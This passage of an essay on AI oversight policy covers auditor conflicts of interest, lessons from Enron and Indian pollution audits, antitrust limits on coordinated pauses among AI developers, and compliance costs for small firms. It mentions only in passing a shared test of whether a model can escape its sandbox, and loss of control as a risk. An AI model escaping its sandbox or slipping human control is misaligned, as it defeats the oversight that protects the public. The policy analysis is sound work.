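An auditor can also depend on a client for other work. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from advising it, and Enron collapsed the next year amid an accounting scandal. Anthropic wants evaluators that hold no equity in it and don't depend on it financially or operationally. One of its chosen evaluators is Accenture, a consultancy that formed a business group in 2025 to help clients use Claude. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but it profits when customers trust Claude.

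The best evidence on remedies comes from pollution audits. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report an experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, each factory picked and paid its auditor, and auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and repeated some of their measurements. In the second year they also paid these auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that had broken the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

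The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which change mattered most. Some of the changes would be easy to apply to AI. Companies could pay into a fund that assigns the auditor, and a second team could repeat a sample of each audit. Random assignment is harder with only a few qualified evaluators, each of whom may already have worked for the company. Repeating audits also increases the chance of a leak, because a second team receives the same secrets.

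The United States chose other remedies after Enron. A 2002 law made auditors of listed companies register with a new oversight board, which inspects their work. It also banned them from selling many other services to their audit clients, made lead partners rotate every five years, and had independent directors choose the auditor. In a 2016 study of foreign companies listed in America, Lamoreaux found that auditors the board could inspect issued more warnings than those whose governments blocked inspection. Some auditors still committed fraud under this supervision. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission shut down the audit firm BF Borgers for fraud that affected more than 1,500 filings.

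In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece about the Accord, Desai (2026) asks, "Who audits the AI auditors?" The question is fair, although her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain if companies had to use accredited assessors. The Accord's independent board committees resemble part of the 2002 reform, but the Accord has no equivalent of the oversight board. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which help with some of the same problems, but OpenAI wrote those rules and can change them.

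*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023), which models regulatory markets with game theory, finds that rewarding private regulators only when they catch offenders can backfire. Companies learn to behave just well enough for the level of inspection they face, and regulators have less reason to improve their inspections. The paper recommends paying regulators routinely and withholding payment when they miss something they should have found. The government would then need its own occasional checks to discover what they missed.

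### Agreements among rivals

The developers in the payoff table could solve their problem by signing a contract to wait three months. Competition law makes that risky, because an agreement between rivals to hold back a product looks much like a cartel.

Two cases against carmakers show why judges are wary. In 1969 the American government accused the leading manufacturers of using a joint research agreement to delay pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the scheme. Both groups could have described their meetings as technical cooperation for the public good.

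Genuine concern for safety isn't a sufficient defence either. American engineers once had a professional rule against bidding on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978, holding that a trade can't decide for itself that competition is bad for the public. Even an agreement to do more than the law requires can prompt an antitrust investigation. In 2019 the Justice Department opened one into four carmakers that had accepted stricter emissions limits in a deal with California, though it dropped the case a few months later.

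*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops the relevant work and tells the other developers, who stop too until they have adequate safeguards. The paper gives four ways to set this up. Each developer could decide for itself under public pressure, the developers could sign an agreement, they could all accept the findings of one auditor, or a law could require the pause. An agreement between developers raises the antitrust problem most directly, and a law largely avoids it because the companies would be following a legal requirement rather than conspiring.

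The White House's support for the Accord doesn't settle whether its signatories are complying with antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that officials' knowledge and approval didn't excuse price-fixing by oil companies, because Congress hadn't authorised it. Writing a shared test for whether a model can escape its sandbox is probably legally safe, especially if each company decides separately what to do with the result. Agreeing that nobody will release a model before June is much riskier.

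The Defense Production Act lets the US government sponsor agreements among competitors for national defence, with officials present, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 so that medical suppliers could coordinate during the pandemic. A similar agreement might cover a pause after a dangerous discovery, but it would apply only to companies that joined, and foreign authorities could still object.

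### The public or the incumbents

Competition law also bears on a wider complaint, that big AI companies favour joint rules because small rivals can't afford to comply. If an annual audit cost £2 million, it would take 0.01% of the revenue of a developer with £20 billion a year, but 20% of the revenue of a start-up with £10 million. The fee could force a careful start-up to close but have almost no effect on a careless large developer.

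The usual answer is to exempt small firms. California's SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The exemption protects competition but reduces safety somewhat, because smaller developers will be able to train dangerous models as costs fall, as Bernardi and colleagues argue. A government could instead pay for the small firm's audit, which would cost taxpayers £2 million and avoid the gap in oversight.

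Anthropic's support for regulation shows how hard it is to judge a company's motives. The company supported SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and SB 315, and in June 2026 Amodei called for more regulation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he complains that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. According to The Decoder, he wants compulsory third-party tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, with an agency that can block or withdraw a model. Such an agency might keep out Anthropic's smaller competitors, but it could also have stopped Anthropic's most profitable product.

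Whether a rule would bind the company that supports it is a better test than the company's motive. The agency would pass this test if it were independent. A standard that the Accord's six signatories write for themselves might fail, even though it imposes nothing on start-ups, because the largest companies could claim credit for an audit they had designed. Having no rules can also favour incumbents, since customers who can't compare safety will often choose a well-known company.

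Amodei's model for the agency is the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before they carry passengers. Certification is part of the reason flying is very safe. But even though the law required certification and the FAA had the power to ground aircraft, it let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 Max. Two of these planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.
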